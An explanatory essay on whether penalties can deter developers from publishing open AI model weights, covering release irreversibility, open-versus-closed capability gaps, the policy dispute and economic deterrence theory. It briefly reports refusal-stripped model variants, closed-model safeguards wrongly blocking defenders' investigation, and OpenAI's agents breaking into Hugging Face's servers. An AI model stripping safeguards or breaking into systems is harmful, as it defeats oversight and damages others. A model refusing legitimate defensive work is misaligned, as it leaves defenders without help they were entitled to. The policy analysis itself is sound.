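# Penalties for publishing AI model weights, and whether they deter

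## Why a published model cannot be recalled

In practice, an AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model can turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into a useful output. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the file on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. After that, neither the developer nor any government can collect the copies.

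A rule against publishing a model is therefore hard to enforce in the usual way. A court can order a builder to pull down an illegal extension, but no order can bring back published weights. Penalties can still reach the developer, through a fine, a damages award, or the loss of chips, customers or reputation. Whether the prospect of such a penalty would stop a developer that wants to publish depends first on what the developer gives away by publishing and what it still has that a penalty could affect.

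### What a developer gives up

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to models, from models no outsider can use to weights, data and code released without restriction. The difference that matters for recall, in the middle of the list, is whether users receive the model itself. When someone uses Anthropic's Claude 4 through an app or an API (a channel by which other software sends requests to a model), the model runs on computers under Anthropic's control and the user receives only its answers. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4 receives a copy of the model. Most of these releases are not open source in the strict sense, since the developers hold back the training code and data, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms. But people can run a finished model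 without the training code, and a licence does not delete the copies they have downloaded.

A company that serves a model from its own machines can withdraw it, correct it for every user at once, monitor it for misuse, and ban the people responsible. In 2026, Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned and reported their accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer would very likely never have known. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as "lost permanently" on release. A developer can still publish a fix, as Bengio and colleagues note, but it cannot make anyone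 install it.

People who download a model can remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. Many have neither the skill nor the wish to do so, but CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under a search term for versions stripped of their refusals. Developers are trying to build models that resist this kind of tampering. One approach that has tested well is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this did ten times better than defences added after training, though it may have weakened some useful abilities. They add that nobody can yet reliably measure how well such protection holds up against a real attacker.

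### Kimi K3, and what stays within reach

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a model named Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Beijing government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026) and promised the weights for the end of the month. It published them on Hugging Face on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). A threat of penalties could still have changed the outcome during the eleven days between the announcement and the release, but not after the weights were published.

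The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of release. The number of copies is much harder to establish. *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a list compiled by a Hugging Face user, gives 99,214 downloads as of 28 July. The model's card on Hugging Face shows 2.45 million, apparently a later reading of the same counter. Neither figure is a count of complete copies, and a copy on a private disk leaves no public trace.

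Nobody can find and delete every copy of a published model, but access to it can still be restricted. Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined one will look for a copy elsewhere. Commercial services are also unusually important for K3 because an ordinary computer cannot hold its 1.56 terabytes in memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible machine. Most people who use K3 presumably rent it from a company, which authorities can locate and put pressure on through its bank and suppliers.

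Moonshot AI keeps some control over the larger companies that sell access to its K3 model. The licence in *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the weights free of charge, but a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence binds the people who download K3 and does not limit what Moonshot may publish. A developer that has published one set of weights can still keep the next model closed, and outsiders have some leverage over that model because the developer will need chips, money and customers for it.

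### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

How much a release gives away depends on how good the model is. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot and the maker of the GLM models have become especially important publishers of strong open weights. Meta, Google and France's Mistral also publish open weights, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019.

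AISI compared the cyber skills of two of the Chinese models with those of closed models. In one test, models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In the other test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI concludes that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

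That estimate covers only cyber skills, and the network test, which AISI treats as the weaker evidence, had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. On the other hand, closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI does not predict that open models will repeat that jump on the same schedule.

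K3's results suggest the caution was sensible. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together, and The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. It looked closer on general ability. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, ranked Moonshot third for peak performance, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. (Interconnects also signed the industry letter defending open weights, discussed below.) Broader estimates of the gap range from four to eight months in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to "less than one year" in Bengio and colleagues. The evidence supports little more precision than a gap of some months, probably fewer than twelve.

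Defenders can use those months to prepare. That interval also limits what barring a single release could achieve, because if other developers keep publishing, one of them may well release a comparable model soon.

### Whether any release should be barred

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that release is irreversible. On 24 July 2026, after K3's announcement but three days before its weights appeared, 25 companies and organisations conceded in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar strength. They add that outside researchers can examine an open model and repair its flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.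 A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), carries more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Many of the signatories sell the chips or rent out the data centres on which open models run, which is a reason to read the letter with some care but does not make its arguments wrong.

At least one real case supports the defensive argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, though one case is not enough to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

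AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further, arguing that restriction is itself a hazard. If the best models are always closed, it argues, everyone depends on a few firms whose products outsiders cannot properly inspect, and hidden faults are more likely to go unnoticed. It concludes that restriction should require specific evidence of harm and be used only when no less burdensome remedy would work. The essay grants that an open model "may be impossible to withdraw", but it relies heavily on the claim that the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible help. That claim dates from August 2025, and the jump in cyber capability that AISI measured in April 2026 makes it harder to rely on now.

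Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. Some critics had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its closed-model business. Amodei denied ever seeking one and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that a ban on US businesses using Chinese open models, which some officials were reportedly considering, would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He disagreed with the signatories about who benefits from wide access. He feared that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admitted that the testing would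 have to be global, including China, to be effective.

The signatories would rather have protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but irreversibility makes waiting for a demonstrated harm riskier with an open model. A company can switch off a closed model once the harm appears, whereas the damage from an open one can continue after everybody has agreed that the release was a mistake. Waiting may still be right if the harms are small or the benefits large. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to judge this, by a model's marginal risk, meaning how much its release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that a series of releases can each add a small, acceptable risk and together add a great deal. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, but they say developers should not publish weights without first assessing the risks,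 including what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

The camps are closer than the exchange of letters suggests. Amodei rejects a blanket ban on open weights, and the AI Frontiers essay accepts restriction where a risk is unacceptable and no milder measure would contain it. They disagree about what evidence should be enough to block a particular model's release, and who must produce it. A mandatory test also needs a consequence for a developer who publishes a model that fails, and Amodei's post does not specify one.

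### Three kinds of rule

A penalty presupposes a rule, and a release could break a law, a contract or a voluntary pledge.

Governments have so far mostly legislated for disclosure. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to document their models and share how they manage risk. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that official bodies recognise withholding the weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear mechanism for bringing it about. Members of the US Congress have proposed going further, with bills that would allow open release only for low-risk frontier models, AI Frontiers reports. The law on publishing weights also differs between countries.

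A private contract could also penalize publication. A developer might promise an investor, a chip supplier or a government customer that it will keep a certain model closed, and would then owe compensation if it published the weights. Public examples of such contracts are hard to find.

Voluntary pledges are much more common. Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many AI companies have published safety policies that commit them to apply stated safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold of dangerous capability. These safeguards may include not releasing the model to the public. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in this way because of cyber concerns. But the company usually sets the threshold and runs the tests itself, and Zhang doubts whether such commitments would hold under real pressure.

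When no law, contract or pledge covers a release, a government that wants to punish the developer has to find some other offence, as happened with K3. The Trump administration weighed sanctions after the model's debut, but according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the accusation against the Chinese labs concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. That complaint is about how a developer made its model, and it would stand even if the weights had stayed private.

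## When a penalty after the fact deters

A penalty can discourage a release only if the developer expects to avoid it by keeping the weights private. If a Chinese lab expects the US to sanction it for distillation whether or not it publishes its weights, the threat of those sanctions gives it no reason to withhold them. Deterrence depends on how the extra punishment for publishing compares with the value of publishing.

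Economists usually do this weighing with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by doing so than from the best other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits.

### The basic condition

The relevant gain for a developer, B, is how much more it would get from releasing the weights than from its next best option, which might be running the model on its own machines and selling access. If a release would earn $500 million and selling access would earn $200 million, B is $300 million. Becker counts "psychic" income along with money, so B can also include prestige, or the satisfaction of staff who believe that AI ought to be open.

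Let S be the size of the penalty, converted into money, and p the probability that someone imposes it. The developer ends up with B if no penalty comes and with B − S if one does, so on average it gains B − pS. It has no reason to release when

p × S ≥ B

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters as much as losing $100 for certain.

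A penalty deters a developer from publishing weights only to the extent that publishing makes the penalty more likely. Suppose a lab expects a 40% chance of a $1 billion sanction if it publishes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Publishing adds ten percentage points, so the sanction deters the release about as much as a certain loss of $100 million would. Stigler makes the same point about courts that convict innocent people. Besides being unjust, these convictions encourage crime, because obeying the law gives people less protection from punishment.

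In theory, the condition is easy to meet. Becker observes that if deterrence were the only aim, a society could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1, set the punishment above the gain, and reduce offences "almost at will". Societies stop short of this because police, courts and prisons cost money. Punishing the publication of weights involves different costs, and the punishment is uncertain for different reasons.

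### After the weights are out

Unlike a car thief, a developer that publishes weights under its own name wants everybody to know, so detection is nearly certain and takes almost no effort. Moonshot, for example, announced K3's release eleven days in advance. A developer could instead leak the weights anonymously or blame a thief, but it would then give up most of the credit. Becker's p is the probability of conviction, which combines the chance of catching an offender with the chance of convicting them once caught. For a release, almost all the uncertainty is about whether a government, a supplier or an industry body will act against the developer.

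There are good reasons to doubt that punishers will carry out their threats once a developer has published its weights. When a factory pollutes a river, a regulator can fine it for every day it pollutes and stop when it complies, which gives the owner a reason to comply and the regulator a reason to keep fining. A developer that has published its weights can no longer comply, so the only benefit of punishing it would be the effect on later releases, by the same developer or by others who are watching. If that benefit doesn't justify the effort and expense of punishing, the sensible choice after the release is not to punish. A developer that foresees this will discount the threat before the release, when it was supposed to deter.

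Game theorists call a threat credible if the punisher will still have reason to carry it out after the act. For a penalty on publishing weights, that depends partly on how many future releases the punisher hopes to influence. A government that expects ten more dangerous models from developers it can punish has reason to punish the first release to deter the rest. It has much less reason if it expects a developer it cannot punish to publish comparable weights within months.

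Whether a penalty deters also depends on how much the punisher would lose by imposing it, because that affects whether the threat is believed. Becker distinguishes fines, which transfer money and cost society almost nothing beyond collection, from punishments such as prison, which hurt the offender and also cost everyone else money. Most of the sanctions available against an AI developer also impose some loss on the punisher. A chip supplier that cuts off a developer loses a customer, and a government that ends a partnership loses whatever it was getting from it. A fine brings in money, so on this ground alone the threat of a fine is easier to believe, though a government may have trouble collecting one from a company abroad.

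Enforcers also have their own interests. Stigler points out that laws are enforced by an agency, not by "society", and that the agency needs an incentive to act as well as a mandate, which he calls "an elegant admonition". An official who acts against a popular model can expect complaints from the businesses that use it, and will have a hard time claiming credit for a later release that never happened.

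Delay weakens the threat further. A successful release brings users and attention within days, while a fine may take years of investigation and appeal. Economists account for delay with a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. If the factor is 0.8, a dollar three years away is worth about 51 cents now. To deter a developer who stands to gain $300 million and has an even chance of being punished, an immediate fine would have to be $600 million. If the fine arrived three years later, it would have to be nearly $1.2 billion.

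### Losing a continuing benefit

Many sanctions take away a relationship rather than a lump sum. Becker measures the cost of a prison sentence as the prisoner's forgone earnings, with later years discounted, plus the value of the lost freedom. He notes that the same sentence therefore costs more to people who could have earned more outside. Exclusion from a supplier, a partnership or an industry body works similarly, because the loss is greatest for those who valued the relationship most.

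Suppose the relationship is worth v a year to the developer. This should be the value over the best substitute, because a developer that can buy nearly the same service elsewhere loses very little. If the exclusion is permanent and the first loss comes a year after the release, the total cost is

dv + d²v + d³v + ... = dv / (1 − d)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this requires. Suppose the developer would gain $300 million from releasing the weights, the relationship is worth $50 million a year to it, and the discount factor is 0.8. The developer thinks there is an even chance that the other party will end the relationship. In today's money, losing the relationship would cost $40 million in the first year, $32 million in the second, about $26 million in the third, and $200 million over all future years. The even chance halves that to an expected penalty of $100 million, which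 is less than the gain, so the developer releases the weights.

At those odds, the threat would deter only if the relationship were worth $150 million a year. If exclusion were certain, $75 million a year would be enough. Losing the original relationship, worth $50 million a year, would not deter even if exclusion were certain, because the loss would be $200 million and the gain $300 million.

The result depends heavily on how much the developer values the future. A start-up that may run out of money next year has good reason to use a low discount factor, and at 0.5 permanent exclusion costs it only $50 million. For a secure company with a discount factor of 0.95, the same exclusion would cost $950 million, and the company would hold back even at 50-50 odds. A threat to end a long relationship therefore works best on established, patient companies and badly on a developer that is gambling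 on one big release to survive.

Another weakness of permanent exclusion is that it leaves the punisher with nothing more to take from the developer if there is a second release. The penalty lacks what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra punishment that a further or larger offence brings. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5, he writes, might as well take $5,000. Likewise, if a developer faces the same exclusion for publishing a mildly risky model as for publishing a very dangerous one, and the dangerous one would win more users, it may as well publish the dangerous one.

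A temporary exclusion is a weaker threat than a permanent one, but it preserves some leverage against a second release. In the example, a three-year exclusion costs the developer about $98 million, roughly half as much as a permanent one. On the day the exclusion starts, the years after it ends are still worth about $102 million to the developer, which it would lose if a second release made the exclusion permanent. A punisher has to choose how much leverage to use to deter the first release and how much to keep for the second.

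If the odds of punishment stay the same from one release to the next, a developer that keeps publishing becomes more likely to be penalised at least once. Stigler shows that if each offence carries a probability p of detection, the chance of at least one detection over n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an even chance of punishment each time, a developer that publishes three models has an 87.5% chance of at least one penalty. But the assumption of constant odds is doubtful when developers don't know whether the punisher is willing to act. A developer that publishes once and is not punished will probably conclude that the odds were lower than it thought, and so will its competitors.

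### Certainty and severity

In the formula, raising p by a tenth has the same effect as raising S by a tenth. Many people with experience of courts disagree. Becker quotes one who held that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and the early statistics he had supported this view. Smigel and Ehrlich had compared US states on seven serious crimes, including murder, robbery and car theft. Both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment went with fewer offences, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Such comparisons are weak evidence of cause, since a wave of crime can also overwhelm the police and lower the conviction rate.

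The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the much larger body of later research in 2013. He found the evidence for certainty far more consistent than the evidence for severity, but noted that nearly all of it concerns the chance that the police catch the offender, and much less of it the chance that punishment follows. When a developer publishes weights, the chance of catching them is already close to 1, so the best-supported way to strengthen deterrence can add little. The remaining option is to make punishment more likely after detection, which has less research behind it.

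There is still a practical reason to make punishment more certain before making it harsher. Becker suggests that governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished rarely and harshly because catching more criminals would have meant paying for more police, judges and juries. A government dealing with a public release has already found the developer, so it saves very little by leaving punishment uncertain.

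It is unclear how far any of this applies to companies. Becker shows that certainty outweighs severity only for offenders who like risk, meaning they prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same average result. People who dislike risk respond more to severity. A large, profitable company with a lot to lose may well belong in that group, and its board could worry more about a small chance of a ruinous penalty than about a near-certain modest one. A start-up with little money cannot lose more than it has, so increasing the penalty beyond that amount adds no deterrence, and raising the odds of a smaller penalty is likely to be more effective.

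Becker's assumption of calculated choice is also more plausible for companies than for burglars and most other individuals, because companies have lawyers to estimate the odds of a penalty and accountants to estimate the losses. But the executives who approve a release may get the praise while the shareholders pay the fine, so the best choice for the company may not be the best one for the executives.

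The felony statistics apply even less to states. A government that wants its national champion to publish can repay the company's fine, replace the chips it lost, or refuse to let foreign courts collect. Each of these reduces S, and the government may accept the expense in exchange for influence. When a state backs the release, the threat has to outweigh the state's gain as well as the developer's, and research on crimes such as car theft can't be used to estimate how large that threat would need to be.

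### Punishing the release or the harm

An act-based penalty applies when a developer publishes the weights, whether or not harm follows. A harm-based penalty applies only if harm occurs and someone traces it to the released model. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared two closely related approaches, safety regulation and liability for accidents. He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

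A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), works out the mathematics. Someone who may cause an accident can spend money on care, which makes the accident less likely. Ideally they would weigh that spending against the full expected harm. Under liability they weigh it against what they expect to pay, which is

chance of harm × chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and their assets

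Open weights fit this formula well. In another invented case, a release has a 2% chance of contributing to a $5 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. If victims would sue successfully one time in four and the developer owns $1 billion, its expected payment is only $5 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. Shavell gives two reasons why injured people may not sue, that the harm is hard to trace to its source and that it is spread thinly over many victims. Both are plausible with a model that strangers have downloaded, altered and run on their own machines. A harm-based penalty also comes later than an act-based one, because the harm has to happen first.

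An act-based penalty avoids these problems, since nobody has to wait for a disaster or prove where it came from. But in Shavell's model the regulator cannot see how much risk each party poses, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. That standard requires too much care from people who pose little risk and too little from people who pose a great deal. A rule against publishing any model above a certain size would have the same fault, because it would block some large, harmless models and allow some small, dangerous ones. Liability does better here because it leaves the decision to the party that knows most about its own risk.

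Sometimes, though, the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not. Shavell extends the model to these cases, in which a standard can correct for the parties' optimism. A government laboratory with secret information about biological weapons might have such knowledge when it tests an AI model.

He concludes that it is generally best to use regulation and liability together. The regulator sets a somewhat lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of liability pushes the riskier parties to exceed it. The exception is when people are so unlikely to sue, or the responsible party has so little money, that liability barely changes anyone's behaviour and regulation has to control the risk alone. This may be the usual case for severe harms from open weights.

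This result is hard to carry over because Shavell assumes that parties obey the standard, which they must meet before they may start the activity. A developer determined to publish can break the rule, and a regulator that acts even a day later is too late to prevent publication. Like any other penalty, an act-based penalty therefore deters only if the chance p that someone imposes it, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the gain from publishing. Its advantage over liability is that p can be much higher.

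### Stopping harmless releases

A threat can be too weak to stop a dangerous release, but it can also stop releases that would have done no harm, which economists call over-deterrence. This is especially likely with open weights because the publisher gives the model away. Most of the benefit goes to users and very little to the publisher, so B can be small even when a release is very valuable to the world.

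A university group might gain the equivalent of $1 million in grants and reputation by publishing a harmless model. If the rule is so vague that the group sees a 1% chance of a mistaken $150 million penalty, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, and the group keeps its model private. The developer in the earlier example, with $300 million to gain, would publish despite the same 1% risk. So a severe penalty under a vague rule tends to deter the developers with the least to gain first, and they are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

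Raising the penalty to catch the determined developer makes this worse, unless the rule also becomes clearer about who has broken it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, describe a similar problem in which companies cannot predict what they will owe because judges make mistakes, and this uncertainty discourages them from entering a market or trying something new. They argue that when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, it can be worthwhile to assess each company's risk in advance and set safety standards accordingly. A company that met the standard would be free of liability in some situations and face a smaller penalty in others.

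Shavell's combined approach would keep a developer liable even if it had met the standard. The case for protecting such a developer instead depends largely on how good the standard is. If tests before release can reliably find dangerous abilities, protecting developers that pass them does little harm and encourages useful releases. But current tests can miss such abilities, and complete protection would leave a developer little financial reason to look for problems the official tests did not cover.

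## What a developer gains by releasing

Developers do not disclose B, the gain from publishing that a penalty has to outweigh. Outsiders cannot work it out from sales alone, because a closed model or a later release might have brought in some of the same money. An unknown start-up, a chipmaker, a government-backed company and a laboratory that believes in openness publish for different reasons, and the same fine would affect each very differently. Some developers fit more than one description.

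### Start-ups that need to be noticed

Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its director of product, Zixuan Li, explained in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* why it later switched to open models. He said American companies would not use a Chinese firm's API because they need their data to stay in the US. They might still run a downloaded model on their own chips or rent it from an American host, so it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Li also said that Z.ai's top priority was to contribute to research. That may be true, but the commercial explanation is easier to believe because it is less flattering.

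GLM models are free to download, so Z.ai earns its money from people who would rather not run the models themselves, through its API and a subscription for programmers. Li said customers often ask why they should pay for something they can download, so Z.ai has to offer faster service and extra tools such as search. Being known abroad also helps Z.ai sell in China, because Chinese companies pay attention to a model's global reputation. According to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, Z.ai took in 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, and 86.5% of it came from the API and related cloud services. The company still lost 2.07 billion yuan.

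Moonshot also kept its model weights private at first. According to the blog Interconnected, its first Kimi model was received so poorly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. A weak model might have done poorly even with published weights, though. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

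A closed model can reach American customers through the same clouds, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do. Moonshot could hardly have got such a deal when it was almost unknown in the US, but it probably could now. A start-up therefore gains most from its first one or two releases, and B shrinks as the company becomes known. B may also be smaller for France's Mistral, since European customers have less reason to refuse a French company's API. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists Mistral among the companies that earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them, or selling agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks. A company can also do all of this with a closed model.

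### What the valuations show

Share prices and funding rounds seem to offer an obvious measure of B. Moonshot's valuation rose from $31.5 billion in the summer of 2026 to about $50 billion by October, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $300 million in June to $1 billion. Investors were discussing a $10 billion valuation for DeepSeek in April, when it published its V4 model, and by June they had invested at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January. In June, after it released GLM-5.2, its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half,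 loss narrows* (2026).

The increase in Moonshot's valuation is hard to credit to open weights because it was under way before the weights came out. On 22 July, five days before the release, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was already closing the $31.5 billion round and lining up another at up to $50 billion. Its daily revenue had grown at least sixfold since K3's launch, according to Financial Express' *Kimi K3 boom puts Moonshot AI on track for $50 billion IPO*, while Moonshot still had the model to itself. Buyers were evidently willing to pay for K3 before anyone could download it. Some of them may have come because Moonshot had promised the weights, so the promise could have raised the company's value before the release. The dates don't show how much of K3's appeal came from that promise and how much from the model's quality.

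DeepSeek's figures are even harder to interpret. The $10 billion was only under discussion, and about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who already owned nearly 90% of the company, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

By the end of August, Z.ai's shares had fallen about 60% from their June record, although the company kept releasing new models. Competition from K3 and other models is a more likely explanation than openness losing most of its value within three months, so the June rise isn't a reliable measure of what openness is worth. Investors were also unusually keen on the whole industry. Companies raised $47.5 billion in Hong Kong between July and September, a record for a third quarter, driven mainly by demand for AI deals, according to finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI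 vor dem Börsengang* (2026).

Moonshot's valuation rose by $18.5 billion, which at least gives a sense of scale. If publishing the weights accounted for a tenth of that, B would be about $1.9 billion, and a penalty that Moonshot had an even chance of escaping would need to be about $3.7 billion to deter it. If publishing accounted for only a hundredth, a penalty of $370 million would be enough. The increase belongs to the shareholders, but the company also benefits when it sells new shares. To raise $5 billion, it has to give up about 16% of its equity at a valuation of $31.5 billion, but only 10% at $50 billion.

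### Letting others pay for the chips

Serving a popular model takes many chips, and Chinese developers are short of them, partly because of US export controls. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3, and Z.ai has admitted that shortages at busy times affect the quality of its service. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the customers that the developer can't, and those companies pay for the chips and electricity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described this in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* as a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

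The chip shortage raises B by making it less attractive to keep the weights closed. If a company has enough chips for 100,000 subscribers and a million people want the service, other hosts take very few sales from it, because it could not have served most of those people anyway. Moonshot's licence should also bring Moonshot some income from the larger hosts. A developer could partly ease the shortage by having a big cloud company host a closed model under contract, but it would not reach the smaller hosts or the customers who insist on running their own copy.

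Once a developer has enough chips, the other hosts become its competitors. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that they push prices towards the cost of computing. Wing's *Kimi*, an analysis from a venture capital firm, assumes that a closed API keeps 80% of its revenue as gross profit, while a service built on open weights keeps 45%. At those margins, if customers spend $250 billion a year on running models by 2030, as some forecasters expect, developers could lose nearly $90 billion a year to hosts and chipmakers. This is best treated as a rough upper limit, because it assumes that all the work moves to open models.

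### Giving a model away to sell something else

Nvidia would collect a good share of that money. It publishes the Nemotron family of open models, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes this as a bet that models people can customise will increase demand for Nvidia's chips and software. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers needs chips no matter who made the model. Nvidia therefore has a lot to gain from open weights in general, but much less from any particular release. If a rule blocked its most capable Nemotron, it could publish a smaller one, and customers could still buy its chips to run other developers' models.

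Alibaba gives away Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The cloud's AI revenue helps justify spending roughly $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Hugging Face has more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, according to the Manhattan Institute, and some of their developers will presumably find it convenient to rent computing from Alibaba. But a closed model that runs only on Alibaba's cloud gives customers a more direct reason to use that cloud, and Alibaba has tried both approaches.

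### Closing the best model

In April 2025 Alibaba said that all its Qwen3 models were open source, Fortune (2025) reported. It later kept a larger model, Qwen3-Max, closed. It also kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed while publishing less capable models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and it began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Alibaba's release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights in August 2026 as a strategic shift.

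Meta has also moved back and forth. After several generations of open Llama models, it launched the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, and in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Neither company appears to have suffered much for closing its best models. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it had few paying Llama customers to lose.

A closed model is commercially appealing because nobody else can sell it without the developer's permission. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly fifteen times that of a year earlier, and in October some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses, US$600b computing deals* (2026). That is thirty times Moonshot's valuation. But Anthropic also has stronger models and easier access to American customers, so neither this comparison nor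 Moonshot's rise is good evidence of whether closing or releasing a model makes more money.

Alibaba's and Meta's choices are better evidence of B than any valuation. A company that is free to publish a model but keeps it private presumably expects to do better that way, so B for that model is zero or less. For Alibaba, B seems to have been negative for Qwen3.7-Max and positive for Qwen3.8-Max. K3 may have caused the change, because customers have less reason to pay for a closed model when they can download a similar one. Even so, B is unlikely to be enormous now if it was negative one version earlier.

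### Releases that a government values

China's government gains from open releases in ways that don't appear in a developer's accounts. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have put Chinese technology into people's work worldwide and may improve those people's views of China. They also challenge the high prices of the leading American companies. Sharma compares them to the network equipment Huawei sold with the help of cheap state credit, which many countries later found very hard to replace. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models may return for the next version and buy Chinese chips and cloud services to go with it.

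The developer can recover some of this value. A government-backed fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek, according to Mint. That was only 2% of the round, which the fund had at one point planned to lead. Political favour may be worth more to a company than direct funding, but it is much harder to measure.

A closed model would give Beijing little of this influence, because part of the appeal abroad is that a government can run the weights on its own machines and keep them for good. Delaying a release would sacrifice less influence, as long as the model was still among the best available to download. Beijing may also change its mind about open releases. The Next Web noted a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. If they went ahead, a developer that published anyway could lose the government support that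 had made publishing attractive.

### Openness on principle

According to The Next Web, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has argued that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. He may well believe this, but his company also needs people abroad to use its models, so the statement alone doesn't show how much he would give up for the principle.

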